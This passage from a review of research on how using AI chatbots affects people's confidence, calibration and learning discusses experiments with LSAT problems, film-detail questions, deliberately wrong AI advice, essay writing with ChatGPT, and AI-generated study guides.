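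When a chatbot has supplied an answer, a person's confidence could come from understanding the subject or from trusting the chatbot. Most experiments use a single confidence rating, which mixes the two.

### Logic problems with ChatGPT

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, gave people 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). Each problem appeared beside a chat window, and participants had to send GPT-4o at least one message before they answered. They rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, and at the end they estimated how many problems they had solved.

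In the first study, 246 people using AI solved an average of 13.0 problems but thought they had solved 16.5. GPT-4o alone solved 13.7. The study had no control group, so the researchers used data from a 2021 study by Jansen and colleagues, in which 3,543 people solved an average of 9.5 of the same problems without AI. They estimated that the tendency to overestimate was about twice as strong with AI. But the two groups took part years apart, and people weren't randomly assigned to them.

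The second study had its own comparison group and offered everyone a £0.50 bonus for an accurate estimate, in case people had judged themselves carelessly.

| | ChatGPT (245 people) | No AI (207 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved (of 20) | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Problems they thought they had solved | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Confidence in right answers (0–100) | 86 | 78 |
| Confidence in wrong answers (0–100) | 83 | 73 |
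| Chance that a right answer got a higher rating than a wrong one | 0.62 | 0.61 |

ChatGPT raised people's scores by 3.6 points and their estimates by 3.5, so they overestimated by about as much as people without it. Their resolution was no worse either. The last row gives resolution as the area under the curve (AUC), the usual measure in this field, which is 0.5 if confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones at all. Without ties, gamma equals 2 × AUC − 1, so both groups had a gamma of a little over 0.2. Confidence was an equally poor warning signal with and without ChatGPT.

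Accounts of this research often leave out the comparison with people who worked alone. Aalto University's press release, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, warns that ChatGPT users overestimated their scores but does not mention that this group did too. Koch's (2026) review of research on AI and self-assessment, *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, concludes that the gap between estimated and actual performance widens with AI, but the second study does not support that conclusion.

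Uneven exclusions weaken the comparison, however. The researchers recruited 250 people for each group but dropped 43 from the group without AI and only 5 from the other, mostly for finishing too quickly. Those who remained in the group without AI may have been unusually careful, which could have made them better or worse calibrated than the original 250.

### Overestimating the AI

In the first study, participants also estimated how many problems ChatGPT would have solved alone. Their average estimate was 17.7, four more than it actually solved. The answers varied so much that some participants must have entered impossible numbers above 20, but the average was also about 18 in subgroups whose answers varied little. Participants thought they would have solved 11.6 problems without ChatGPT, about two more than people in the 2021 study did.

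Much of the overestimate may therefore have come from misjudging ChatGPT. About 59 percent of participants said they relied on it heavily, often copying in the question and accepting the answer. A person who does this and believes ChatGPT solves 18 out of 20 problems has good reason to expect a score of about 18. If the model did solve 18, her estimate would be accurate, but she would not understand the problems any better.

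Everyone in the experiment had to consult ChatGPT, which makes the results harder to apply to ordinary use. People who would have solved a problem alone saw an AI answer anyway, and the experiment can't show whether people turn to AI when they feel stuck. Aalto University reports that most participants rarely sent more than one message per problem. Some may have sent that one only because they had to.

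### AI literacy

People who rated their technical understanding of AI higher on an AI literacy questionnaire did not solve more problems, and they overestimated their scores on the problems slightly more, with correlations of 0.21 and 0.20 in the two studies. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, told Aalto University that he would have expected them to judge their own performance better.

However, the questionnaire measured what people claimed to know, and someone who rates herself generously on AI may also overestimate her test score. People in the group without AI did not fill it in, so it is unclear whether the link has anything to do with using AI.

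The same problem affects a later experiment by members of the same team. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) asked 559 people how much they plan, monitor and evaluate their own thinking when they work with AI. People who reported doing this more tended to overestimate their scores by a larger amount, with a correlation of 0.18.

### What happened to the Dunning–Kruger effect

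Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported in 1999 that people who do badly on a test tend to overestimate their performance, while people who do well tend to underestimate theirs. Fernandes and colleagues conclude that this *Dunning–Kruger effect* disappears when people use AI, but their conclusion depends on how they define the effect.

In their statistical model, each person has a skill level θ, and her chance of solving a problem is Φ(θ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance she *believes* she has is

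Φ((θ + b) / σ).

The bias b is positive if people generally overestimate themselves. The noise σ is above 1 if people's estimates differ less than their skills do, which would happen if people had little idea how skilled they were. Fernandes and colleagues count a pattern as a Dunning–Kruger effect only if both b is above 0 and σ is above 1. In the second study, σ was 1.53 without AI and 1.13 with it. The interval for the AI group, from 0.93 to 1.36, includes 1, so they conclude that the effect was absent in that group.

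The table shows the beliefs calculated from these estimates for two people, one who solves 5 of the 20 problems and one who solves 15.

| | Estimate by someone who solves 5 | Estimate by someone who solves 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI (b = 0.75, σ = 1.53) | 10.4 (+5.4) | 16.5 (+1.5) |
| With AI (b = 0.63, σ = 1.13) | 9.7 (+4.7) | 17.5 (+2.5) |
| With AI, if σ were exactly 1 | 9.6 (+4.6) | 18.1 (+3.1) |

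Even in the last row, where the effect is absent by the researchers' definition, the weaker person overestimates by more. The same was true of the actual participants in the first study, where the 110 lowest scorers overestimated by 4.5 problems and the 22 highest by 1.7. The difference between low and high scorers was smaller with AI than without it but did not disappear.

AI may have weakened the pattern by making people's scores more alike. More than half of the participants in the first study solved 14 to 16 problems, and nobody solved more than 16. When most people submit ChatGPT's answers, their scores depend little on their own skill, so there is less variation for their estimates to reflect. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that AI may have made people equally skilled but still unaware of how well they were doing.

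### Saying "I don't know"

Participants in the LSAT experiments had to answer every problem. In ordinary life, people who notice that they do not know something can say so. Psychologists call this *judgment suspension*, and it is one way to act on the warning that difficulty provides.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people still decline to answer when they can ask an AI. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that people rarely describe online, so that a language model would probably make up an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong. For example, its answers about a character's pet in *Joseph: King of Dreams* included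 a monkey, a falcon and a dove, but the pet is a cat.

In Study 1a, people could send each question to the live model, which failed to respond to about a tenth of requests. To rule out any effect of these failures, the researchers instead showed people one of three answers the model had given earlier in all the later studies. In Studies 2 to 4, some people also earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing for declining to answer.

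| Study | People | Money at stake | Declined to answer (no AI / AI) | Answered correctly (no AI / AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | No | 36% / 6% | – |
| 1b | 310 | No | 44% / 3% | – |
| 2 | 812 | No | 17% / 1% | 28% / 10% |
| 2 | | Yes | 21% / 2% | 33% / 17% |
| 3 | 843 | No | 32% / 2% | 28% / 11% |
| 3 | | Yes | 41% / 8% | 27% / 16% |
| 4 | 853 | No | 35% / 1% | 27% / 7% |
| 4 | | Yes | 39% / 7% | 27% / 14% |

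People with AI almost never declined to answer, and they gave far fewer correct answers than people without it. Some must have accepted a wrong AI answer to a question they would have got right alone.

In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside every question, as AI summaries do above search results. People declined to answer about as rarely as when they had to request the AI's answer, so the effect does not depend on deciding to consult an AI.

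In Study 2, when no money was at stake, average confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. People without AI were right 28 percent of the time, so on average they were well calibrated. People with AI were right 10 percent of the time, so their average confidence was 66 points too high. The averages include questions that people declined to answer, which probably got low ratings, but this can explain little of the difference. Even if everyone without AI had rated those questions zero, their average confidence on the questions they answered would have been only about 36.

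The payment rule helps to show whether monitoring or control failed. If p is a person's chance of being right, answering earns her an average of

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 cents,

so she should answer only if she thinks p is above one half. With AI and money at stake, average confidence was 74, and at that level of confidence answering is the right choice. The main failure was in monitoring, because people believed answers that were wrong. It was an expensive failure. At the rates in Study 4, the six questions would have cost someone with AI about 39 cents and someone without it about 4.

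Money made people somewhat more cautious. In Study 3, they asked the AI about an average of 4.5 of the six questions when money was at stake and 5.3 when it was not. They also declined to answer more often when money was at stake, whether or not they had AI. The researchers had expected money to have less of this effect on people with AI, but found no sign of this in any of the three studies. Money also made people with AI more accurate. They may have trusted their own memory more or looked up answers elsewhere, but the researchers did not record whether they looked anything up.

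The scoring rules make these accuracy figures slightly harder to interpret. "Green", one of the three stock answers about a turtle's color, counted as correct. So would "white", which a person could have taken from one of the answers about the football uniform. Someone who copied every answer could therefore have averaged up to 11 percent, about what people with AI scored when no money was at stake.

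### Is it unreasonable to believe the AI?

People have good reason to defer to a source that is usually right. If the student's chatbot has answered hundreds of factual questions correctly, she should probably believe what it tells her about tetanus, even though she can't check it. By that reasoning, a person who stops saying "I don't know" when she gets access to AI is still using good judgment, because she has found a better source than her own memory.

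Marcoccia and colleagues reply that their AI was usually wrong, so accepting its answers can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But whether delegation is sensible depends on what people have reason to believe, and the participants were neither told that this AI was unreliable nor given feedback that would have shown it. When the researchers gave the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but often answered the others correctly.

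Suppose a participant thinks the AI is right about films 80 percent of the time and her own guesses are right 30 percent of the time. Under the payment rule, she would expect to gain 6 cents by following the AI, lose 4 cents by guessing, and break even by declining. If the AI is actually right 10 percent of the time, following it will cost her an average of 8 cents, but she made a reasonable choice given what she believed.

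The design does show that people often could not tell from a wrong answer alone that it was wrong. There is also some evidence that people sometimes deferred without careful thought. They asked for advice less often when money was at stake, even though the advice was the same. Some may have had doubts but ignored them when no money was at stake. A stronger test would let people see how often the AI had been right before they decided whether to trust it. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether advice that is usually correct has the same effect on how often people decline to answer.

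The researchers counted whether people gave an answer, so their results don't show that people mistook the AI's answer for their own knowledge. A person who types "blue" because the AI said so might still say "I don't know" if asked what she remembers from the film.

### When the advice is right half the time

In the first experiment of *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), 359 people worked on seven problems from an extended version of the Cognitive Reflection Test. About two thirds of them could consult GPT-4o, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the correct answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

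People were free to ignore the AI, and they consulted it on about half of the problems. When they consulted it, they followed 93 percent of its correct answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones, so they had some ability to detect bad advice, but not much. They solved 71 percent of problems when the AI was right and 32 percent when it was wrong, while people without AI solved 46 percent.

The wrong advice was hard to detect because it was the answer many people would have thought of first. The AI therefore often confirmed an intuition that may already have felt right. A wrong answer that conflicted with people's intuition might have made them more suspicious.

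At the end, people with AI rated their overall confidence at 77 percent and people without it at 65 percent. Shaw and Nave emphasize that confidence rose even though about half of the AI's answers were wrong. But people with AI also solved slightly more problems, roughly 51 percent compared with 46, so they were overconfident by about 26 points, compared with about 20 without AI. This difference is much smaller than in the film experiment, where almost all of the advice was wrong.

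People's confidence did not fall reliably as they received more wrong answers. But a single confidence rating can't show how sure they were of each answer, so Shaw and Nave asked for a rating after every problem in their third experiment. They report that using the AI raised confidence even after errors.

Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They don't consider it always irrational, since deferring to a statistically better system can be the best choice. In their experiment, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

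### Was fluency the cause?

A fluent answer might make people confident because it is easy to read or comes quickly, but they might also be confident simply because they now have an answer, or because they trust the source. Fernandes and colleagues' LSAT studies and the film experiments can't separate these causes, because they compared people who had AI with people who did not. Shaw and Nave also varied whether the AI was right, but not how easy its answers were to read. Marcoccia and colleagues say their results could be due to trust, to fluency, or to a feeling that giving an answer has less of a downside once one is available.

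In the LSAT study with its own comparison group, people with ChatGPT were more confident even though they took about twice as long (52 minutes compared with 25), partly because they had an extra questionnaire to fill in. People usually feel surer of quick answers than slow ones, so speed alone is unlikely to explain the ChatGPT users' confidence.

Koch, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) kept the AI and varied its explanations. In experiments with 301 people, longer explanations made people more confident in the AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This comes closer to testing fluency, but length is not the same as ease. A long explanation takes more effort to read, and people may take its length as a sign of expertise. The participants were also judging the AI's answers, not their own knowledge.

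*Explaining Too Much?* tested whether more explanation also makes people overestimate their own performance. Its 559 participants worked on ten LSAT-style problems, chosen so that each of the study's two AI models solved five. One group saw only the AI's answer, another also saw a summary of its reasoning, and a third saw the full *reasoning trace*, the text a model produces as it works towards an answer.

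| | Answer only | Answer and summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved (of 10) | 6.2 | 6.1 | 5.5 |
| Problems they thought they had solved | 7.9 | 8.1 | 7.9 |
| Overestimate | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| AUC | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Workload (0–100) | 44 | 46 | 45 |

People trusted the AI more when it explained more, but their estimates of their own scores hardly changed. Those who saw the full trace overestimated most because they solved fewer problems. Their lower scores may not be due to the trace, since that group also used a different model and had to press a button to see its final answer.

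Fernandes and colleagues nevertheless favor an explanation based on fluency. People who saw explanations rated the chat as more interesting and exciting, and people who gave it higher ratings overestimated their scores more. But those ratings don't measure how easy the chat felt, and the workload ratings, which come closer, were almost the same in all three groups. Some participants found the full trace hard to follow, and one asked the AI to "dumb it down".

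How certain an AI sounds may also matter. Koch describes an experiment by Li and colleagues (2025) in which people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence an AI expressed, and stayed raised after the AI was gone. Explanations can help. In *Knowing (not) to know*, von Zahn and colleagues (2025) let experts make predictions themselves or hand them over to an AI. Experts who had received explanations of how the AI made its predictions judged their own performance more accurately. Koch suggests that explanations help when they show people where their reasoning differs from the model's.

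To test the effect of fluency directly, researchers could give everyone the same wrong answer from the same AI and vary only how easy it is to process, for example by making the sentences awkward or delaying the answer slightly, as Topolinski and Reber did with solutions to problems. They would also need to ask people how easy the answer felt and let them say "I don't know".

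## What does writing with AI do to the writer's knowledge and to judgments of it?

If the student with the vaccine book had to write an essay on vaccines, she would probably discover that she could not explain them, because she would have to decide what to write after "the body makes antibodies". Teachers set essays partly because they expect an essay to reflect what its author understands. With AI, she can hand in a good essay that she did not write and only partly understands.

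### How writing exposes gaps

To write an explanation, a person has to recall what she knows, choose what is relevant to the question, connect the points, and put each claim into words. She can get stuck at any of these steps. She may remember nothing, or remember ten facts and not know which ones answer the question. She may know that vaccines lead to antibodies and that protection can last for years, but not how the two are related. Each time she gets stuck, she learns what she needs to look up.

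Writing is an imperfect check on what the writer knows. A student who writes with the book open may retrieve very little from memory, and a sentence as vague as "Vaccines train the immune system" can hide a gap in her knowledge from both her and her readers.

How much of this work remains depends on what the AI does.

| What the AI does | Retrieve | Select | Connect | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
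| Answers her questions | Partly | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Edits her draft | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Partly |
| Writes the draft | No | No | No | No |

AI editing can also hide a gap in the writer's knowledge. Suppose the writer says that vaccines produce antibodies "and so" give lasting protection, and the AI adds a clause about memory cells. She reads the new sentence, thinks it makes sense, and never learns that she couldn't have written it herself. When AI writes the whole draft, she can still check it, but she is judging an explanation she can already see, like the people who judged a word pair with both words in view.

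*Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work on "reactive writing", in which people evaluate and build on an AI's ideas before developing their own. It also cites an experiment in which a language model's opinionated suggestions changed both the views people expressed and the attitudes they reported afterwards. A writer may therefore finish an essay sincerely holding an opinion she never had to work out.

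### An essay with AI, then tests without it

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) measured both what students knew after writing with AI and how much they thought they knew. The 211 participants were Middlebury College undergraduates who each studied an unfamiliar topic: blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing.

1. Students answered five multiple-choice questions about their topic.
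2. They had up to 35 minutes to learn about it and write an essay of about 500 words. Everyone had an introductory text and could search the web. About half could also use AI, and found a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o open on their computers.
3. They rated their knowledge of the topic from 0 to 10 and then answered five new questions without notes or AI.
4. About a week later, 204 of them returned. They answered ten more questions and wrote another essay on the same topic in 20 minutes, again without help. The researchers had not told them to expect more tests.

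| | Average without AI | Effect of access to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated knowledge, same day (0–10) | 4.8 | +0.02 |
| Test score, same day | 56.3% | +6.7 points |
| Essay quality, same day (0–10) | 6.2 | +0.2 |
| Self-rated knowledge, a week later (0–10) | 3.8 | +0.2 |
| Test score, a week later | 49.5% | +5.1 points |
| Essay quality, a week later (0–10) | 5.1 | +0.3 |

Only the effects on test scores are statistically reliable. On the first test, access to AI raised scores by 6.7 points, or 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 61st percentile. A week later, the gain was 5.1 points, about 76 percent of the original. In standard deviations it was still 0.27, because scores varied less on the longer second test. Contractor and Reyes used standard deviations in a March 2026 draft and estimated that about 110 percent of the gain persisted. Both effects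 are too uncertain to tell whether the gain faded.

Overall ratings of the second essays did not differ reliably, but graders rated the essays of students who had used AI a week earlier as clearer by 0.30 standard deviations and more relevant to the question by 0.26.

Some of the gain on the first test may come from cheating. About 17 percent of students with access to AI broke the rules on the tests, compared with 5 percent of the others. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating explains at most a third of the effect. But about a third of the students with access to AI did not use it, so the effect on those who did was probably larger, around 0.40 standard deviations.

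Students with AI learned more, even though they spent a smaller share of their time on writing activities, such as drafting and taking notes, and a larger share on reading and searching. Editing was the only writing activity that took up a larger share of their time, perhaps because they were revising the AI's text. Both groups worked for about 33 minutes and had little reason to hurry, since nobody could leave early. Contractor and Reyes caution that students outside a laboratory often use AI to save time, and may then learn less overall even if they learn more per minute.

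### Asking for explanations or for text

Students used the AI in very different ways. One asked for a detailed account of blockchain and followed up with "What does proposing a new block mean?" Another asked for a response paper of at least 500 words, pasted a lightly edited version back into the chat, and asked how many words it had.

Contractor and Reyes used a language model to sort the conversations into *augmentation*, where the AI worked with the student, and *automation*, where it did the work for her. The table shows the differences, in standard deviations, between each group and the students who had no AI. A few students did both and are counted in both rows.

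| How students used AI | Students | Test, same day | Test, a week later | Essay, same day | Essay, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For explanations or feedback | 43 | +0.44 | +0.29 | +0.05 | +0.22 |
| To write text for them | 29 | +0.33 | +0.19 | +0.54 | +0.02 |

Students who had the AI write for them handed in much better essays than the control group, but when they wrote without AI a week later, their essays were no better than the control group's. In the first session, an AI detector flagged 54 percent of their text and 21 percent of the text from students who asked the AI for explanations. A teacher who read only the first set of essays would have thought that the students who had the AI write for them had learned the most.

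The evidence that explanations led to more lasting knowledge is weaker. On the later test, students who asked the AI for explanations and those who had it write text differed by 0.10 standard deviations, less than the standard error of either estimate. Students also chose how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed from the start. Those who had it write text spent 17 percent less time reading and searching, and they might have done so without AI too.

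These results also don't show that people know less after having AI write an essay than after writing it themselves. The students who had AI write their essay scored somewhat higher on both tests than the control group, though not reliably. They had the same introductory text as everyone else and time to read it, and they may also have learned something from the AI's essay.

### What the students thought they had learned

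Students rated their knowledge just after finishing their essays, when a polished page might have made them overconfident. Ratings were almost identical for students with and without AI, so any such effect was no greater for those with AI.

Students with AI seem not to have noticed that they had learned more than the control group. In the control group, test scores rose by about 26 points over the session and self-ratings by 3.2. At that ratio, the extra 6.7 points gained with AI would have put those students' self-ratings about 0.8 above the control group's. The actual difference was 0.02, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.4 to 0.4. This comparison is rough, since the size of the learning gain is uncertain and the two tests used different questions, but it gives no sign of a false sense of understanding. Students with AI didn't feel noticeably more skilled or effective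 either, although they enjoyed the task more.

One possible reason is that the students who used AI discounted their essays because they knew it had helped. Another is that both groups judged themselves mainly by how much they had read. A single rating per student can't distinguish these explanations or show whether students knew *which* parts of the topic they had understood. Contractor and Reyes break down test scores and essay quality, but not self-ratings, by how students used AI, so some students who had AI write their essays may still have been overconfident.

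In the second session, Contractor and Reyes also asked students how many test questions they had answered correctly, and how many they would have got right in the other group. They used these answers to calculate how much each student thought AI access had helped, or would have helped.

| | Students who had AI | Students who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated own score | 37% | 38% |
| Estimated benefit of AI to themselves | 3.8 points | 25.2 points |
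| Estimated benefit of AI to others | 10.6 points | 14.1 points |

The true average effect was 5.1 points. Students who had used AI gave estimates close to this, while the control group overestimated it about fivefold. Some in the control group may have imagined having AI during the test itself, which would have helped them far more.

The AI group's accuracy is less impressive than it looks. Only the average of their estimates was close to the average effect, and individual estimates were about 15 points away from it. Forty-five percent of the group thought AI had made no difference, 38 percent thought it had helped, and 17 percent thought it had harmed them. Students who cannot feel a small effect will tend to answer "no difference", and will look accurate whenever the true effect is small. The Turkish students who practiced with GPT Base also thought it had done them no harm, but they were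 wrong because the small effect happened to be negative.

Both groups underestimated their scores, which averaged 51 percent. The students may not have counted lucky guesses in their estimates. On a test with four options per question, a student who knew 37 percent of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 53 percent on average.

Students also had sensible general views about AI. When asked how it affects learning in college, 54 percent of those who gave a usable answer said the effect depends on how people use AI. But a student can hold this view and still not know whether she understands a paragraph she has just accepted from AI.

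### How the gain compares with other experiments

Contractor and Reyes combined their results with 22 estimates from 13 other randomized experiments. They included only experiments in which students had AI while learning, a control group did not, and everyone then took a test without AI. On average, the students who had AI while learning scored 0.18 standard deviations higher on the test.

The results varied so widely across uses of AI that their average is a poor prediction for any one use. In the Turkish math classes, GPT Base lowered exam scores by 0.19 standard deviations. In an experiment with 95 undergraduates who reviewed construction engineering, AI raised scores by 0.86 when students had a structured framework for writing their prompts and by 0.09 when they did not. In Nigeria and Sierra Leone, chatbot practice that was built into lessons or led by teachers raised scores by 0.21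 to 0.26.

The average is also less certain than the number of estimates suggests, because several come from the same experiment and share a control group. The analysis includes only students, so it leaves out experiments with working programmers and people recruited online, such as those of Shen and Tamkin and of Liu and colleagues, which found that AI harmed unaided performance. Participants in most of the included experiments studied subjects such as math, coding or medicine, so the results offer little evidence about writing.

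Contractor and Reyes mention two further results on how AI affects work people must later do alone. In a 2025 experiment by Lira and colleagues, people who practiced writing cover letters with AI did 0.41 standard deviations better on a test 24 hours later. In a study of Chinese secondary schools by Strömberg and colleagues (2026), AI raised homework scores but lowered exam results. The losses were concentrated among students who finished their homework unusually fast and scored unusually well on it, which suggests that AI had done it for them.

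None of this shows whether people judged their learning accurately, because the meta-analysis covers test scores and not confidence.

### Better essays without measurable gains in knowledge

An essay can improve even when a test detects no change in what its author knows. For *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness*, Fan, Tang and colleagues (2024) asked 117 university students to read about AI, differentiated teaching and scaffolding (temporary support for learners), and write an essay on education in 2035. The students, who wrote in English as a second language, spent two hours reading and writing without special help, then an hour revising. While revising, some could consult ChatGPT, some a human writing expert and some a set of automatic checking tools, while a control group had no extra help. ChatGPT could give advice but not write the essay.

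Essays revised with ChatGPT improved by about two points more than those in each of the other groups. But the groups did not differ reliably in how much they had learned about AI in education or in how well they could apply that knowledge to healthcare.

This doesn't contradict the Middlebury result. With 35 students in the ChatGPT group and 30 in the control group, the standard error of the difference is about a quarter of a standard deviation, so the study could easily have missed a gain of 0.27. Students also got ChatGPT only after spending two hours with the material, which left little chance for it to help or harm their learning.

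Students with ChatGPT did not feel more competent at the task either. They rated themselves 2.77 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.78 in the control group. If they had taken their improved essays as proof of their ability, their ratings should have been higher. But they were rating how well they had done the task, not how well they understood the topic.

Fan and colleagues warn of "metacognitive laziness", in which learners leave the planning and checking of their work to AI. Their evidence comes from clicks and keystrokes. During revision, students with ChatGPT tended to go back and forth between the chatbot and their essays, while the control group more often returned to the reading and the instructions. Overall, though, the ChatGPT group opened the instructions and grading criteria more often than the control group did, and their planning and monitoring were no less frequent. Students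 can also think about their essays without clicking on anything, so "laziness" is a possible interpretation of the pattern and not something the study measured directly.

Fan and colleagues explain why AI might have this effect by citing Alter and colleagues' finding that difficulty triggers analytical thinking. The experiments with hard-to-read fonts failed to replicate, but the explanation doesn't depend on them, because a writer who can't connect two ideas has found a real gap in their understanding.

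### Remembering and owning the text

The best-known experiment on writing with AI measured how much people felt the text was their own and how well they remembered it, but not how well they understood it. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) divided 54 people into three equal groups, who wrote essays with a language model, with a search engine, or with no tools. Each person wrote in three sessions while the researchers recorded their brain's electrical activity. Eighteen returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used the language model wrote without it, and those who had written without tools used it.

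Kosmyna and colleagues found that people who wrote with a language model had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays, and had trouble quoting them accurately. They conclude that relying on AI may impair thinking, and they raise concerns about its long-term effect on learning.

The experiment is too small and its measures too indirect to establish this. In their *Comment on* the paper, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that a study of this kind would need about 159 participants. They also find that two passages in the paper report opposite quoting results for the fourth session. They note that weaker connectivity could reflect shifts in attention, a different strategy or lower motivation. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reports that scientists urge caution about such a small experiment.

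Quoting is a weak measure of learning because it tests memory for wording rather than understanding. Stanković and colleagues add that sentences from a language model may be more complex and so harder to quote. Kosmyna's group also asked people about the arguments in their essays, which would have been a better test of understanding, but did not report the results. People who used a search engine could quote their essays about as well as those who used no tools, so relying on an outside source did not by itself impair recall.

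The lower sense of ownership may have been accurate. Stanković and colleagues point out that the interview questions were about authorship, so the answers may reflect how much of the text people had written. That share can be modest with an ordinary chatbot. Among the 98 people in Su and colleagues' experiment who had one available from the start, an average of 47 percent of the final essay matched the chatbot's replies word for word. Students who wrote code with ChatGPT also claimed less of it as their own.

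A writer can be right about how much of an essay is hers and still misjudge how well she understands it. Suppose two students each let AI write half of an essay, and both say that half of it is theirs. One expects to answer 80 percent of questions about her essay's argument correctly, the other expects 50 percent, and both get 50 percent. Only the first overestimates her understanding. Because both gave the same answer about ownership, an experimenter can detect the difference only by asking the students to predict their scores and then testing them.

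Few writing experiments ask writers how well they know the topic and then test them on it. Only Contractor and Reyes did both. Fan and colleagues asked how competent people felt, and Kosmyna and colleagues asked about ownership and satisfaction. Su and colleagues asked 398 people whether they felt in control, were content with their essays, and would be comfortable publishing them under their own names. But someone might be comfortable publishing an essay because she agrees with it, even if she couldn't defend it.

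A low sense of ownership could still be a useful warning. A student who remembers that the AI wrote the paragraph on memory cells has a reason to check whether she can explain it herself. If she remembers only that the AI helped with the essay, she may doubt all of it, including the parts she worked out alone. A student who gives an AI her own argument and asks only for better sentences may feel that the result is not hers, even though she understands every step.

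## Can AI tools keep or restore the warning?

A student tests herself when she checks whether she can explain a paragraph that AI wrote. She is unlikely to do this every time, but a tool could prompt her to, or could require her to do some of the work before it helps. The table shows five ways a tool might do this for the student learning about vaccines.

| Method | What she does | What difficulty could tell her | Main cost |
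|---|---|---|---|
| Answering first | Writes down how she thinks vaccines work before she sees an explanation | What she did not know beforehand | Time, and poor guesses if she knows very little |
| Filling gaps from memory | Closes the text and completes "After an infection, ___ cells remain in the body" | Which facts she cannot recall | It tests only the missing words |
| Explaining back | Puts the chatbot's explanation into her own words | Which steps she cannot connect | Time, and feedback that may be wrong |
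| Hints | Works out the next step from a clue | Which steps she cannot take alone | Slower progress |
| Feedback on predictions | Predicts her score, takes an unaided test and compares the two | How far to trust her confidence | She has to take a test |

Any of these might help her learn without helping her judge what she has learned, or the reverse, so a good experiment has to measure both.

### Answering before seeing help

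*Pretesting* means trying to answer questions before being taught the material. Akgun and Toker (2025), in *Struggle First, Prompt Later*, tried it with ChatGPT in an undergraduate statistics course. The students had learned a simple version of the chi-square test, which compares observed counts with expected ones. They then had to work out whether password strength differed between a company's departments, which requires a version they had not learned. One group could ask ChatGPT immediately. The other first had to answer five questions about the problem without help, such as how to calculate the expected counts.

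On a multiple-choice test about a similar problem, the 29 students who had answered first averaged 92 percent and the 31 others averaged 79 percent. The difference, about 1.5 standard deviations, is very large for a single class, and some of it may have other causes. The five questions also told students what to look for in ChatGPT's explanations, and the researchers excluded anyone who left the questions unanswered, which could have removed unmotivated students from only one of the groups.

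In a second experiment, all 78 students answered questions first. Some got a fixed set, and others got questions an AI coach adapted to their replies. The groups scored 86 and 84 percent, so the adapted questions gave no detectable advantage. Akgun and Toker report that adapting the questions helped more in a third experiment, where the task was more open-ended.

An earlier report of the first experiment, *Evaluating the Effect of Pretesting with Conversational AI on Retention* (2024), suggests that answering first may also help learners assess their knowledge more accurately. The first two experiments didn't test this, because they didn't ask students how much they thought they knew. A student who tries and fails to answer learns what she didn't know before the explanation, but not whether she understood the explanation itself. If people notice changes in ease, a clear explanation might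 feel especially easy after ten minutes of struggle and leave her overconfident.

Answering first probably works best for people who already know something about the topic. Akgun and Toker describe a similar web search experiment by Giebl and colleagues, in which people with some prior knowledge benefited most. Akgun and Toker's own students also had some prior knowledge, since they had just learned the simpler chi-square test. But the students who had to explain wind turbines before using AI did worse on a transfer test, especially if they knew little about the topic.

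A first attempt also doesn't replace later practice. *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?* (Akgun and Toker, 2026) reports on 89 students who all answered questions before a lesson on regression and then had three practice sessions with an AI over seven weeks. Students whose AI quizzed them with adapted questions scored 78 out of 100 on the final test, those with a fixed set of questions scored 75, and those who could ask the AI anything scored 67. Only the difference between the adapted-question group and the ask-anything group was statistically reliable.

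### A study guide with blanks

Klopukh (2026), in *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Generated Study Tools on Learning and Metacomprehension*, measured both learning and confidence. The participants, 273 undergraduates at the University of Maryland, read six texts of about 900 words on topics such as volcanoes and monetary policy. They had five minutes for each text, and then predicted what percentage of questions about it they would answer correctly. After that they studied each text for another five minutes in one of three ways:

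- 92 students reread the text.
- 91 saw the text next to a study guide, an outline of the main points that ChatGPT had written.
- 90 saw the text next to the same kind of guide with 20 blanks in it. Each blank had a menu of four possible answers.

The students then predicted their scores again and took a multiple-choice test. Each text had eight questions about details and five that required connecting ideas.

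| | Rereading | Plain guide | Guide with blanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | 54% | 52% | 54% |
| Overconfidence after first reading | 5 points | 8 points | 6 points |
| Overconfidence after studying | 11 points | 15 points | 6 points |
| Resolution after first reading (tau) | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Resolution after studying (tau) | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.35 |

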